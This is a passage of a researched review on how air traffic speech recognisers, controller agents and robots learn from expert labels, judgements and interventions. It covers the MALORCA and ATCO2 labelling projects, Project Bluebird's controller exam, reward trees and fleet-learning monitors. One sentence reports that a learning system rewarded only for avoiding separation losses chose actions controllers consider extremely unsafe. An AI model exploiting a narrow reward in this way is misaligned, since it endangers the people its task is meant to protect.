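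Transcribers have to know the phraseology. "Climb to two thousand" and "climb two two thousand" sound alike, but the second could mean 22,000 feet. Active or retired controllers often do the work. Each hour of raw recording takes eight to ten hours to transcribe, according to *ATCO2 corpus* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Veselý and colleagues, 2023). An hour of speech with the silence removed takes about a person-week. The two figures are consistent because the channels are mostly silent. At Vienna, 21.1 hours of traffic contained 3.84 hours of speech, according to *Cost Reductions Enabled by Machine Learning in ATM* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2019). At that ratio, an hour of speech would take 44 to 55 hours to transcribe.

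Untrained transcribers on the ATCO2 project took up to 50 hours to transcribe an hour of speech, including extra tagging, and trained ones took as little as 20. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Nigmatulina and colleagues, 2023) reports the same fall but credits it to machine-made drafts that people only had to correct. Training and the drafts probably both helped, but the figures do not separate their effects.

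Someone must also label the command that the words express, because the software enters that command. Four annotators gave four different labels to "speedbird eight six one resume own navigation proceed direct rapet". One recorded only a direct route to the waypoint RAPET, another recorded only permission to navigate independently, and the other two combined these in different ways. Helmke and colleagues consider none of the four labels wrong. European air traffic organisations and their suppliers later agreed on common rules for such labels. Adapting an earlier recogniser to Düsseldorf by hand, and assessing it there, had cost about €1.3 million.

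### How MALORCA made its own labels

MALORCA, a European project on machine learning for controller speech recognition, tried to avoid most of this cost at Prague and Vienna. Its system combined three trained models. An acoustic model related sounds to units of speech, and a language model estimated which word sequences were likely. A command prediction model listed the commands a controller might give each aircraft at that moment.

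The researchers first trained the acoustic model on general English recordings. They built the language model from the official grammar of radio phraseology and less than four hours of transcribed controller speech. For each airport, they also had 18 hours of untranscribed speech with matching radar data.

The command prediction model divided the airspace into squares about one nautical mile across. For each type of command, it marked the squares where controllers had given that command before. Other rules flagged improbable results, such as a climb for an arriving aircraft or a change of ten hectopascals in the reported air pressure within five minutes.

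Training then went in rounds:

1. The first recogniser transcribed a quarter of the recordings, about 4.5 hours.
2. The researchers trained the command prediction model on about two hours of machine-made transcripts.
3. That model sorted the 4.5 hours into good and bad training data. As *Speech recognition technology for air traffic controllers* (2018) explains, the system treated any command outside the predicted set as a recognition error.
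4. The researchers retrained the acoustic and language models with the sorted transcripts.
5. The improved recogniser transcribed half the recordings, about nine hours, and the cycle continued until it had used all 18.

Nobody had to check the machine's transcripts one by one, but people still had to transcribe the test recordings, which came to 3.84 hours of speech for Vienna and 4.69 hours for Prague.

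Saarland University's *Malorca* describes models that could improve every day and learn a new waypoint once controllers began to use it. In its experiments, however, the models learned offline from stored operational recordings. Daily retraining would also need new test data. An old test set contains no examples of a new waypoint, so someone would have to transcribe some to check whether the model had learned it.

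### What happened to the errors

The command prediction model also screens what the finished system displays. If it rejects a command, the display shows nothing and the controller makes the entry by hand. The table gives results before and after this screening, as percentages of the commands that controllers gave.

| Measure | Vienna, first models | Vienna, after 18 hours | Prague, first models | Prague, after 18 hours |
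|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before screening | 67.2 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 93.7 |
| Wrong before screening | 18.9 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Correct after screening | 60.0 | 85.2 | 79.8 | 91.9 |
| Wrong after screening | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Real commands that the model failed to predict | 15.2 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 2.3 |

Helmke and colleagues say the project cut errors from 18.9% to 3.2% at Vienna and from 7.9% to below 0.6% at Prague. These figures compare the first models without screening to the last models with screening. Between the first and last models, errors before screening fell by about two-thirds, but errors after screening doubled.

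Errors doubled because the screening became less strict. As the command prediction model learned from more transcripts, the average number of commands it allowed per aircraft rose from 14 to 53 at Vienna and from 28 to 70 at Prague. The screening then rejected fewer correct commands but accepted more wrong ones. On Prague's 5,339 test commands, this added roughly 646 correct entries and 17 wrong ones.

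That trade-off is good if controllers notice the wrong entries, because filling in a blank takes a few clicks, while an unnoticed error leaves false information on the display. Helmke and colleagues report that controllers detected every misrecognition in earlier trials. But in the later Vienna simulation, 4% of instructions were still missing or wrong, which suggests that controllers may not always notice errors.

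The first 4.5 hours of data cut the error rate before screening to 7.4% at Vienna and 2.2% at Prague, and the remaining 13.5 hours changed it little. Helmke and colleagues extrapolate that eight times as much data would raise correct recognition after screening to 90.2% at Vienna and only 92.6% at Prague.

### ATCO2: 4 hours by hand and 5,281 by machine

The ATCO2 project applied machine labelling on a much larger scale. Volunteers with radio receivers recorded controllers and pilots around ten airports, and software transcribed 5,281 hours of their speech. People transcribed four hours, which the project kept for development and testing. If an hour of speech takes one person a week to transcribe, the whole collection would take that person about a century.

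The software discarded the noisiest recordings, separated the speakers, and transcribed the speech. Surveillance data listed the callsigns of aircraft in the area, so the recogniser could favour those callsigns. Another program then estimated whether the speech was in English.

Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a controller says "lufthansa one alfa romeo turn left heading two one zero" and the transcript ends in "two zero zero", the word error rate is only 10%, but the heading is wrong and the transcribed command can't be used.

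Wüstenbecker and colleagues put the word error rate of ATCO2's machine-made labels at about 30%. Models can still learn from such labels because random errors partly cancel out over many examples. In *Lessons Learned in ATCO2*, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues report that a recogniser trained on these labels reached word error rates of 17.9% and 24.9% on public test sets, 6.6 and 7.6 percentage points lower than a model trained on hand-labelled speech from other sources. They also report a rate of 9% on MALORCA's Vienna test set, but this is probably too favourable, because the recogniser that made the labels had learned partly from MALORCA's data and some of that project's hand transcription may have carried over.

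Wüstenbecker and colleagues obtained cleaner labels from YouTube videos of hobbyists who play at air traffic control. Three recognisers transcribed each clip, and a language model merged their versions. In a sample that an expert checked, the merged transcripts had a word error rate of 10.2% for controllers, compared with 16.1% for the best single recogniser. The researchers then trained a small recogniser on 464 hours of speech labelled this way and none labelled by hand. Its word error rate on real ATCO2 recordings was 21.1%, compared with 35.6% for published models trained on smaller hand-labelled sets. The 21.1% rate is still far above the 5% limit that Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues give for a commercial product in *ATCO2 corpus*.

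### HAAWAII and the corrections that controllers make

HAAWAII, a later European project, extended recognition to pilots and to the airspace around London and Iceland. Its software recognised 90% of controllers' commands in real time, and 93% when processing recordings afterwards. Giving it a list of the callsigns in the area added more than 20 percentage points. This operational data improves recognition of each transmission without changing the model. The design also includes a feedback loop, but it only reinterprets a transmission, for example when the software has mistaken a pause for the end of a message.

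When a controller corrects an entry on the display, the correction labels the recording with the command the controller says is right, and this takes almost no extra work. The 2022 Vienna simulation used the time spent on entries as a measure of workload. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have logged controllers' corrections and retrained a recogniser on them, either while it was running or by releasing a new version.

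Products are nevertheless starting to create the necessary records. CERTIUM AI, which Rohde & Schwarz developed with the German Aerospace Center, fills in flight data and flags cases where a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly. ETN's *Tekoäly alkaa tulkita lentäjän ja lennonjohdon välistä radioliikennettä* (2026), a Finnish news report on the product, does not mention it learning from corrections. Austro Control, the Austrian air traffic provider, has introduced a recording system that turns speech into text for incident analysis. In its announcement, *GuardX*, the manufacturer Frequentis presents the system as a basis for later recording voice, radar and controllers' screens together. Such recordings would capture each correction along with the speech and traffic that led to it.

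Entries that a controller leaves unchanged would also be useful as labels, because controllers know what they have just said. Silent acceptance of an advisory, by contrast, reveals little about its quality. In the Vienna simulation, at least 96% of instructions ended up correct on the display. Retraining would still treat any error that a controller missed as a correct answer. A changed entry can also mislead if the controller changed it to match a new instruction.

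Entries that controllers make by hand, without speech recognition, are another possible source of labels. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPEECH-TO-TEXT TOOLS EASE CONTROLLER WORKLOAD* describes a system that can check recognised commands against manual inputs. But 11% of manual entries were missing or wrong in the Vienna comparison, so a mismatch would not show whether the error was in the recognised command or the manual entry.

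### What machine-made labels leave out

Random errors in training data partly cancel out, but a model can learn a consistent error as if it were a real pattern. MALORCA's error analysis describes several gaps that more recordings did not close. Prague controllers sometimes said "start reducing" before a speed. The recogniser mostly got the words right, but the part of the system that turns words into commands had learned from hand-transcribed data in which the phrase never occurred. The phrase appeared 24 times in the machine-made transcripts, but the researchers did not use those to train that part. "Via" followed by a waypoint occurred 43 times in the untranscribed recordings but was absent from both the grammar and the language model.

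Screening by plausibility favours routine instructions. The command prediction model could predict only waypoints that appeared in its training data, and it rejected correct instructions for arriving aircraft to speed up because arrivals normally slow down. In an emergency, an unusual instruction may matter most. The recogniser and the screening model were also trained on the same machine-made transcripts, so the screening model could rate a mistake as plausible in a part of the airspace where it recurred.

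The system recognizes rare commands less reliably for the same reason. At Prague, it correctly displayed 97.5% of the 932 descent commands in the test recordings. At Vienna, it correctly displayed 31% of the 16 commands to maintain speed. People would have to look for rare commands deliberately, and a few hours of expert transcription would help more if spent on them than on another hundred routine descents.

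Radar can only partly confirm a transcript, because it records what the aircraft did rather than what the controller said. If the transcript reads "descend four thousand feet" and the aircraft levels off at 4,000, the transcript is probably right. But the pilot may have misheard the instruction, and the aircraft's movement would then support the wrong transcript. Radar also can't confirm an instruction to change radio frequency, because it doesn't affect the aircraft's path.

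### Why a manoeuvre is harder to check

These gaps can be repaired because anyone who knows the phraseology can replay a recording and work out what the controller said, even if they are not on duty or certified for the airport. The pilot also normally repeats the instruction, which gives a second recording of the same content. If annotators disagree about how to label a command, they can agree on a convention.

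No recording shows which heading a controller should have chosen. Radar can confirm that a turn kept two aircraft apart, but a conflict often has several safe solutions. Filtering the training data to keep only familiar solutions would discard good alternatives, and an advisory tool trained on the rest would learn the local habit.

Recognised speech could still help such a tool by supplying demonstrations. Prague's test recordings contained about 208 commands per hour of traffic, whereas MAHALO had 36 recorded solutions from each controller. Paired with radar tracks, the commands would show what controllers did in thousands of real situations, but an expert would still have to judge whether they chose well.

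## Experts as judges of air traffic agents and fast-jet flying

Experts can also teach a system by judging what it does. This suits tasks where experts can recognise good performance but can't explain what makes it good, and they don't have to demonstrate the task themselves. However, they must first watch the system's behaviour, and someone must then use their judgements to change the system.

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, gives software agents an exam for trainee air traffic controllers, and instructors grade the agents in writing. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) of the University of Bristol ask much less of the judge, who only has to choose the better of two simulated fast-jet flights.

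### A trainee controllers' exam for software

Bluebird's researchers built a simulator of UK airspace called BluebirdDT. Over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, they adapted NATS's introductory course for software and called it Machine Basic Training. The course uses a fictional sector, Medway, and follows the UK regulator's requirements. Instructors test 39 of its objectives in practical exercises.

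Human trainees receive grades in six areas. The researchers left out communication, because the agents send instructions as data instead of speaking, and human factors, such as a trainee's attitude. Four remain:

- *Safety* means keeping aircraft apart, by methods that would still work if the controller gave no further instructions.
- *Controlling* covers the instructions themselves, such as accurate headings and well-timed climbs.
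- *Planning* means preparing for traffic that will interact later.
- *Coordination* means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level.

Developers can let an agent practise on about 30 exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees. The exam consists of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each run, grades every area on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes down the evidence. A certified assessor then considers all the reports together and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area. It must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may.

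The exam would be misleading if aircraft flew differently in BluebirdDT than in the college's own simulator and created different conflicts. Carvell and colleagues therefore replayed in BluebirdDT the instructions that trainees had given on the college's simulator. The average sideways error was below 0.3 nautical miles in all three exercises. At most 8% of aircraft strayed beyond the instructors' suggested limits of 2.5 miles or 500 feet, and the researchers checked those cases by hand.

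### What the instructors criticised

Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, discussing practice runs with instructors and reading training materials. Falcon plans a series of waypoints and levels for each aircraft and improves the plans with CMA-ES, an optimisation method that AI4REALNET also uses. Only Hawk has a second published result.

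| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. Its routes were efficient but did not look like the techniques the college teaches. Controllers expect tidy headings and standard flows, and Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, note that such preferences are extremely hard to write into a cost function. Odd-looking manoeuvres are also harder to express in standard radio phrases. The controlling grade therefore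 partly measures strategic conformance, in this case how closely the agent's methods match the syllabus, and an instructor could mark down a sound solution because it is unfamiliar.

The assessor's first comments on Hawk's coordination gave three examples of aircraft missing their exit levels in two of the exercises. One aircraft missed its level by so much that two other sectors became involved. The assessor added, "No attempt to orbit this aircraft and get the height off was made," meaning that Hawk could have made the aircraft circle while it descended. The developers changed Hawk to give exit levels more priority, and in August every aircraft reached its level.

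The assessor found that Hawk identified conflicting traffic but made short-term plans that "did not always feel fully developed". The developers changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, the assessor noted that Hawk was planning ahead consistently.

Both agents failed on safety even though neither let any aircraft lose separation. In their comments on Hawk, the experts recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to *ensure* separation. An agent fails to ensure separation when, for example, it clears an aircraft to climb through another's level and relies on a later turn to keep them apart. The two may lose separation if the radio fails or the pilot responds slowly. Controllers are taught to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until it is safe to continue.

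A program that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents full marks. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Carvell, De Ath and colleagues criticise an earlier learning system because its reward function penalised only losses of separation, which left the system free to choose actions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe.

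Developers can put some of this standard into software once an expert has explained it. Mallard, a later Bluebird agent, tests each plan in simulation before acting on it, including in cases where the wind changes, pilots respond late or communication fails for 15 minutes. Kent and colleagues report encouraging walkthroughs with controllers and initial tests in simplified scenarios, but Mallard has not yet gone through the full assessment.

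### What a written report adds to a grade

Hawk's four final grades in the first exam were all the same word, so its developers could have concluded from them only that everything needed work. They learned from the comments which kind of error had occurred and, for the missed level, what a controller would have tried.

The detailed grades contain more information than the final ones, but still little. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A grade on a four-point scale contains at most 2 bits, so twelve grades, for four areas in three runs, contain at most 24. Nobody could tell from these grades alone which aircraft a problem involved or how to fix it.

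However, people read the comments and rewrote Hawk's rules themselves, rather than having a program learn from them. They submitted a new fixed version seven months later. Bluebird's process is therefore a slow series of fixed versions, which fits regulators' demand to test each one. An instructor needs an hour and a half to watch three half-hour runs, plus time to write comments.

That pace is far too slow for reinforcement learning, in which an agent may need thousands of practice runs. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that BluebirdDT simulates a single sector at about 50 times real time. It can therefore run a 30-minute exercise in about 36 seconds, while an instructor needs the full 30 minutes to watch it. The simulator also calculates numerical measures during each run, so developers can evaluate agents between exams. Carvell and colleagues plan to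 develop numerical rewards and refine them against experts' feedback.

Hawk's better grades are encouraging but limited evidence that the comments caused the improvement, because they come from one agent and one retest. The study describes a single set of three exam exercises, apparently used in both rounds, so the developers had already received criticism of Hawk's performance on the same exercises before the retest. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how far the improvements carry over to other traffic.

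### Turning comparisons into scores

Bewley and colleagues address the problem that experts can recognize good handling but can't always explain it. They treat the expert's knowledge as entirely unspoken, but acknowledge that a real application would probably add some rules written by hand.

Their method shows a judge pairs of simulated flights and asks which is better. To turn the answers into scores, it uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives every flight a score r and relates the scores to the probability of each choice:

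P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If flight A scores 2 and flight B scores 1, the probability that the judge prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters. With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. In this model, the judge can make mistakes, most often when two flights are nearly equal. A temperature setting controls how error-prone the simulated judge is.

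The learner works backwards from choices to scores. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 8 comparisons out of 10. The odds are 4 to 1, so the best-fitting difference in score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the judge also prefers B to C three times in four, that difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. The model can then predict how the judge would compare A with C, even if nobody has made that comparison. The differences add up to 2.48, so the odds of A over C are 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. This helps considerably when judges have little time, but it works only if their preferences form a consistent order. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent all three choices.

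### A reward that engineers can read

To train an agent, the method needs a reward for each moment of a flight, because a score for the whole flight does not show which part was good. Bewley and colleagues obtain these rewards from a *reward tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the aircraft, such as whether its altitude is below 50 units. The questions draw on 30 measurements, including distance to another jet, roll angle and thrust. Each path through the tree ends in a *leaf*, which holds a reward.

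The reward in a leaf is the average score per second of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time each flight spent there. Suppose a leaf covers flight below the altitude limit, and two 20-second flights pass through it. One scores −40, or −2 per second, and spends 6 seconds in the leaf. The other scores −10, or −0.5 per second, and spends 2 seconds there. The leaf's reward is (6 × −2 + 2 × −0.5) / 8, or about −1.6 per second.

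To build the tree, the program repeatedly adds whichever question most reduces the number of judgements the tree predicts wrongly. It then removes questions that contribute too little to justify the extra size.

Learning proceeds in a loop:

1. The agent flies, choosing actions that should earn a high reward from the current tree.
2. The judge compares the new flight with a few randomly chosen earlier ones.
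3. The program recalculates the scores and grows a new tree from scratch.
4. The agent uses the new tree on its next flight.

The reward changes after every flight, but all of this happens in a simulator, with no system in service.

### Results from judges who were formulas

Bewley and colleagues tested three tasks. In *Follow*, the agent had to turn onto another jet's straight path and stay on it. In *Chase*, it had to pursue a jet that moved erratically, without flying too low. In *Land*, it had to approach a runway safely. The first two tasks lasted at most 20 seconds, and the third lasted at most 25.

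No pilot judged any of these flights. Collecting enough preferences from pilots and other aviation experts would have been costly and hard to organise, so the researchers wrote a scoring formula for each task and used it to pick the better flight. The formula for Chase, for example, gave higher scores for a distance of 20 units, a clear line of sight and level wings, and a large penalty for flying below 50 units. Using formulas also let the researchers check what the agent had learned against a known right answer.

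In the main experiments, the researchers used the formulas to make 1,000 error-free comparisons among 200 flights. They then measured how much worse the agents performed than an agent that used the formula directly as its reward. In the table, 0% means no loss and 100% means performance no better than random actions. The figures are medians over ten repeats.

| Task | Neural network reward | Reward tree | Tree built by the earlier method |
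|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.0% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| Chase | −3.0% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Land | 1.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

The neural network did best on every task, and on Chase its agents slightly outperformed those that used the formula itself. Readability therefore reduced performance, though only slightly on the two harder tasks.

In return, engineers could inspect what the tree had learned. The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves and included the altitude limit of 50. Its agent broke that limit in only eight of 500 test flights. The tree had not learned the preferred distance of 20, since its smallest distance threshold was 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward to a state far from the other jet, which the researchers traced to a single second of one flight.

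They could also trace rewards back to the judgements behind them. The low-altitude leaf was based on 30 seconds of flying from four flights. The judge had preferred the flight that stayed above the limit in all 49 relevant comparisons. If the judge were a real pilot, an engineer could use such a record to find a doubtful rule and ask the pilot the next few questions about it.

The method's performance did not fall much with a quarter of the data, and on all three tasks about 20% of the judgements could be wrong before performance dropped significantly. At normal speed, a pilot would need about 11 hours to watch 1,000 pairs of 20-second flights, but less than three hours for 250 pairs. A pair of Bluebird's 30-minute exercises takes an hour to watch, so 250 pairs would take 250 hours.

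These results are weak evidence of how well real pilots could teach the system. Each formula used only measurements available to the tree, whereas a pilot may react to something that nobody thought to record. The simulated errors also followed the same Bradley-Terry model that was built into the learner. The researchers did test one systematic fault, giving too much weight to the end of a flight, and the method still performed well. They call for studies with several human experts.

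### How much a minute of judgement yields

A judge who only says which of two options is better gives at most one bit of information, however long they spend watching. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether richer questions make better use of people's time. Their program learned to classify words as positive or negative. It could ask a person to label one word, to choose the most positive or most negative word in a set and label it, or to rank a set and mark where the positive words end.

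The researchers timed online volunteers as they answered questions, 83 by choosing and 63 by ranking. In the learning experiments, simulated people based on existing word ratings answered the questions. The table combines the researchers' figures for questions that the program selected to be informative. The rates and total times are calculated from the other columns.

| Question | Maximum bits | Seconds per answer | Maximum bits per minute | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total minutes |
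|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 14 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Choose from two and label the choice | 2 | 5.3 | 23 | not given | not given |
| Choose from four and label the choice | 3 | 6.5 | 28 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 6.9 | 17.3 | 24 | 191 | 55 |

Four words have 24 orders and five places for the boundary, which makes 120 possible answers, or 6.9 bits. The paper gives about 4.3 bits for this case, which does not match its own formula.

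Ranking four words cut the number of answers needed by 85% compared with labelling, but it saved only about 42% of the time. Choosing from four words saved slightly more time. The researchers estimated that ranking ten words gave the most useful information per second, and selecting questions by this measure cut total time by more than 57%. When they assumed different response times, the best question was a choice between two words. A developer would therefore have to time the experts who will do the work, on the task they will do.

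Pilots who judge flights spend most of their time watching them. Comparing two 20-second flights takes 40 seconds of watching and yields at most one bit of information. Ranking four takes 80 seconds and yields up to 4.6 bits, because it settles all six pairwise comparisons. That more than doubles the information per minute, if the pilot can remember four flights well enough to rank them. Four Bluebird exercises would take two hours to watch, and ranking them would still yield no more than 4.6 bits. When behaviour takes that long to watch, it makes sense to ask the expert for written comments too.

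Developers can also save time by choosing what to ask about. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues keep several plausible versions of the classifier and look for questions on which those versions disagree. They avoid questions whose answers would be mostly noise, such as whether "table" is a positive word. For an air traffic tool, this would mean not asking controllers to choose between two equally good headings.

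### Whether experts agree

All these methods assume that experts' judgements reflect a common standard. Carvell and colleagues tested this by asking at least seven instructors to independently grade the same 19 runs, a mix of agents' and human trainees' runs. Watching them at normal speed would take the instructors at least 66 hours in total, far more than the exams themselves required.

The instructors' grades had an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A second measure of agreement, Kendall's W, was 0.64. Both were far higher than when the researchers shuffled each instructor's grades at random. Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees, which suggests the agents' unfamiliar style did not confuse them.

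Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, but at 0.59 a grade can still depend considerably on one instructor's opinion. By a standard formula, the average grades of two separate groups of three instructors would correlate at about 0.81. Using three instructors per grade would take three times as much expert time.

As a rough estimate, if the grades follow a bell curve and ties are ignored, a rank correlation of 0.59 means that two instructors would agree on the better of two runs about 71% of the time. If both try to apply the same standard and make independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 18% of the time. That is just within the 20% error that reward trees tolerated, although that figure comes from a different task and from simulated judges.

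The calculation treats disagreement as error, but experts may simply have different preferences. If five pilots always prefer a quick pursuit and five always prefer a smooth one, their pooled choices split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model gives both flights the same score, as if none of the pilots had a preference. Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate reward tree for each expert and comparing the trees to find biases and trade-offs. But each expert would then have to supply all the preferences needed for a tree, and MAHALO's personal models failed because each controller had supplied too few answers.

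Experts may also disagree with themselves, as controllers did in MUFASA and MAHALO. Bluebird's test compared instructors with one another, not with their own earlier grades, so it can't show how much of the variation in grades comes from individual instructors being inconsistent.

A developer could measure this by showing some pairs twice. A judge who makes independent errors 20% of the time would reverse about 32% of repeated choices. Repeating 50 pairs of short flights would take a pilot about half an hour. More than 16 reversals could mean the judgements are too noisy for a reward tree, though some reversals would be harmless because the two flights might be almost equally good.

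## Robots that call a human and learn from the correction

Bluebird's instructors graded each run after it ended. Roboticists more often let a person take control while the machine is working, then train the machine on what the person did. Robotics has the fullest record of learning from people who are present only some of the time. In 2022, Hoque and colleagues named Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox as companies whose robots or vehicles called remote operators when at risk or stuck.

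One example is a robot arm that packs coffee pods into a holder. One program, the *policy*, moves the arm, and a second, the *monitor*, uses the camera images to estimate whether the attempt is about to fail. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the monitor alerts a person, who steers the arm by remote control until the pod is free and then hands control back. The system stores the camera images and how the person moved the arm. Engineers retrain the policy on the original demonstrations and the stored corrections, and the arm should then need help less often.

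### Who decides when to step in

In a *human-gated* system, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over. A *robot-gated* system uses a monitor to determine when to call the person, who can do other work until then.

People are good at anticipating trouble, but a human-gated system needs their constant attention. Hoque and colleagues point out that nobody can follow many robots at once, and that people tire. A robot-gated system lets people attend to other things, but if the monitor misses a danger, nobody corrects the robot. When the system does call someone, that person has not been following the situation.

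Human time is hard to compare between the two arrangements. If someone watches a robot for an hour and steers it for four minutes, a study could report either four or sixty minutes of human time. With a robot-gated system, the figure is closer to four minutes, plus the time the person needs to work out what is happening.

An advisory tool is human-gated because the controller sees each proposed heading and decides whether to replace it. The controller has to watch the traffic anyway, so the only extra time needed is for considering the advice.

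### Sharing ten people among a hundred robots

Earlier work on robot-gated learning mostly paired one robot with one person. Hoque and colleagues' Fleet-DAgger covers N robots that share one policy and M people who help them, where M is much smaller than N. A person can either steer a robot, which produces training data, or perform a *hard reset*, such as standing a fallen robot back up, which produces none.

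At every time step, the program gives each robot a priority of zero or more. Anyone already helping a robot stays for a minimum time, so that people do not switch back and forth. They stay longer if the robot still has high priority. Each free person then goes to the highest-priority robot that has no helper. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help, even if someone is idle.

C.U.R., the researchers' preferred way of setting priorities, sends help first to robots that have already failed, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, then to robots at high risk of failing. It measures uncertainty by training several networks on different parts of the data and comparing the actions they propose. Suppose one person is free, robot A has fallen over and robot B is uncertain. C.U.R. normally sends the person to A, because a fallen robot does no work. Early in training, however, it sends the person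 to B, because the policy is still poor and A would soon fall again, whereas all the robots learn from the person steering B.

To compare such rules, Hoque and colleagues define the *return on human effort*:

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and human time was counted in hundreds of steps. If 100 robots with 10 helpers complete 5,000 tasks using 20,000 steps of help, the return is (10/100) × 5,000 / (1 + 200), or about 2.5. Halving the help for the same number of completed tasks raises the return to about 5.

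This measure suits a warehouse. A fall matters only because it reduces the number of tasks completed and takes up human time, so enough routine successes can make up for any number of falls. Air traffic control could not use a measure that let routine flights offset a loss of separation. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that a safety-critical system might instead aim to minimise failures.

The researchers tested C.U.R. in simulation with 100 robots and 10 supervisors for 10,000 steps, on two walking tasks and one in which a robot hand turned a cube. The supervisors were programs that had already mastered the tasks. C.U.R. completed more tasks than every alternative on all three, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. With the robot hand, its lead was smaller and it needed more resets. The researchers suspect that the task was too hard for the hand to do without help,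 so it tended to drop the cube again after each reset.

They also ran a physical experiment in which four robot arms pushed cubes towards targets while two people helped over the internet. Each trial had 1,000 pushes. C.U.R. again performed best, but only by a small margin. One explanation they give is that risk is harder to estimate from camera images. Another is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a policy trained on their choices looks uncertain where it needs no help. Networks trained on controllers' solutions might likewise split between a left turn and a right turn when either would be safe.

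Fleet-DAgger's formulation lets the shared policy change after every time step, for all the robots at once. These are live updates.

### Learning to predict when a person would step in

A monitor that estimates risk usually has to learn from failures, which nobody wants to collect from a working system. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) instead trained one on people's interventions in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*. They reasoned that if someone takes over, the situation just before must have looked bad, so their monitor learns to recognise the moments that come before a takeover.

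The monitor also looks ahead, using a network called a *dynamics model* to predict how the scene will change if the robot follows its current policy. It samples 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and calls for help if the predicted scenes look too unlike the human demonstrations. It also calls if the scenes resemble those that came before earlier takeovers, provided this has happened in five of the last ten steps. That condition filters out momentary false alarms.

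Learning took place in rounds. In the first round, the monitor had no interventions to learn from, so a person watched everything. After each round, the researchers retrained the policy and the monitor on all the data collected so far. The model stayed fixed during each round, as it would between versioned updates.

Liu and colleagues compared their system with ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that calls for help when its networks' outputs differ or when it estimates a high risk of failure. They kept the number of interventions about equal for both systems. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded with human help available.

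| Task | Robot | New monitor, round 2 | New monitor, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 2 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut | Simulated | 98.5 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| Threading | Simulated | 93.2 | 98.7 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Packing coffee pods | Physical | 83.5 | 92.5 | 50.9 | 57.5 |
| Assembling gears | Physical | 80.0 | 82.9 | 62.0 | 70.0 |

These results are for the robot and person together, so they do not show how well the robot would perform alone. One person supplied the interventions for each task.

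The researchers also had a person watch the robot throughout and compared the steps that the person and the monitor each marked as dangerous. They scored agreement by dividing the number of steps marked by both by the number marked by either. Depending on the task, the new monitor scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and ThriftyDAgger between 0.04 and 0.20. If the person and the monitor mark equally many steps, a score of 0.3 means that each misses just over half of the steps the other marks. The measure is strict, because a warning that comes a little early counts as a mismatch. Even so, the best of these monitors was far from reproducing a person's judgement.

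In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to many tasks at once. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, uses one prediction model for all tasks and a small monitor for each. They tested it on 12 simulated household tasks and 10 tasks with a physical arm, starting from 50 human demonstrations per task. Each of three rounds added 100 attempts per task. Five people acted as operators and again watched the whole first round.

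With human help available, Sirius-Fleet succeeded in more than 95% of attempts, both in simulation and on the physical arm. The policy's success without help rose by 13% in simulation and by 45% on the physical arm. On five simulated tasks, Sirius-Fleet did better than ThriftyDAgger and two other methods, which either called people too often or let performance drop on some tasks.

Sirius-Fleet adjusts its threshold for flagging unfamiliar scenes to how often people have had to intervene in a task. The published formula appears to be reversed, because it raises the threshold, and so flags fewer scenes, as people intervene more. It matches the paper's description if its input is instead the share of steps that the robot handled alone. With that input, the threshold flags the most unusual 22.5% of scenes in a task that people do entirely and 5.5% in one that the robot does entirely by itself.

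### Why a fixed uncertainty threshold misses danger

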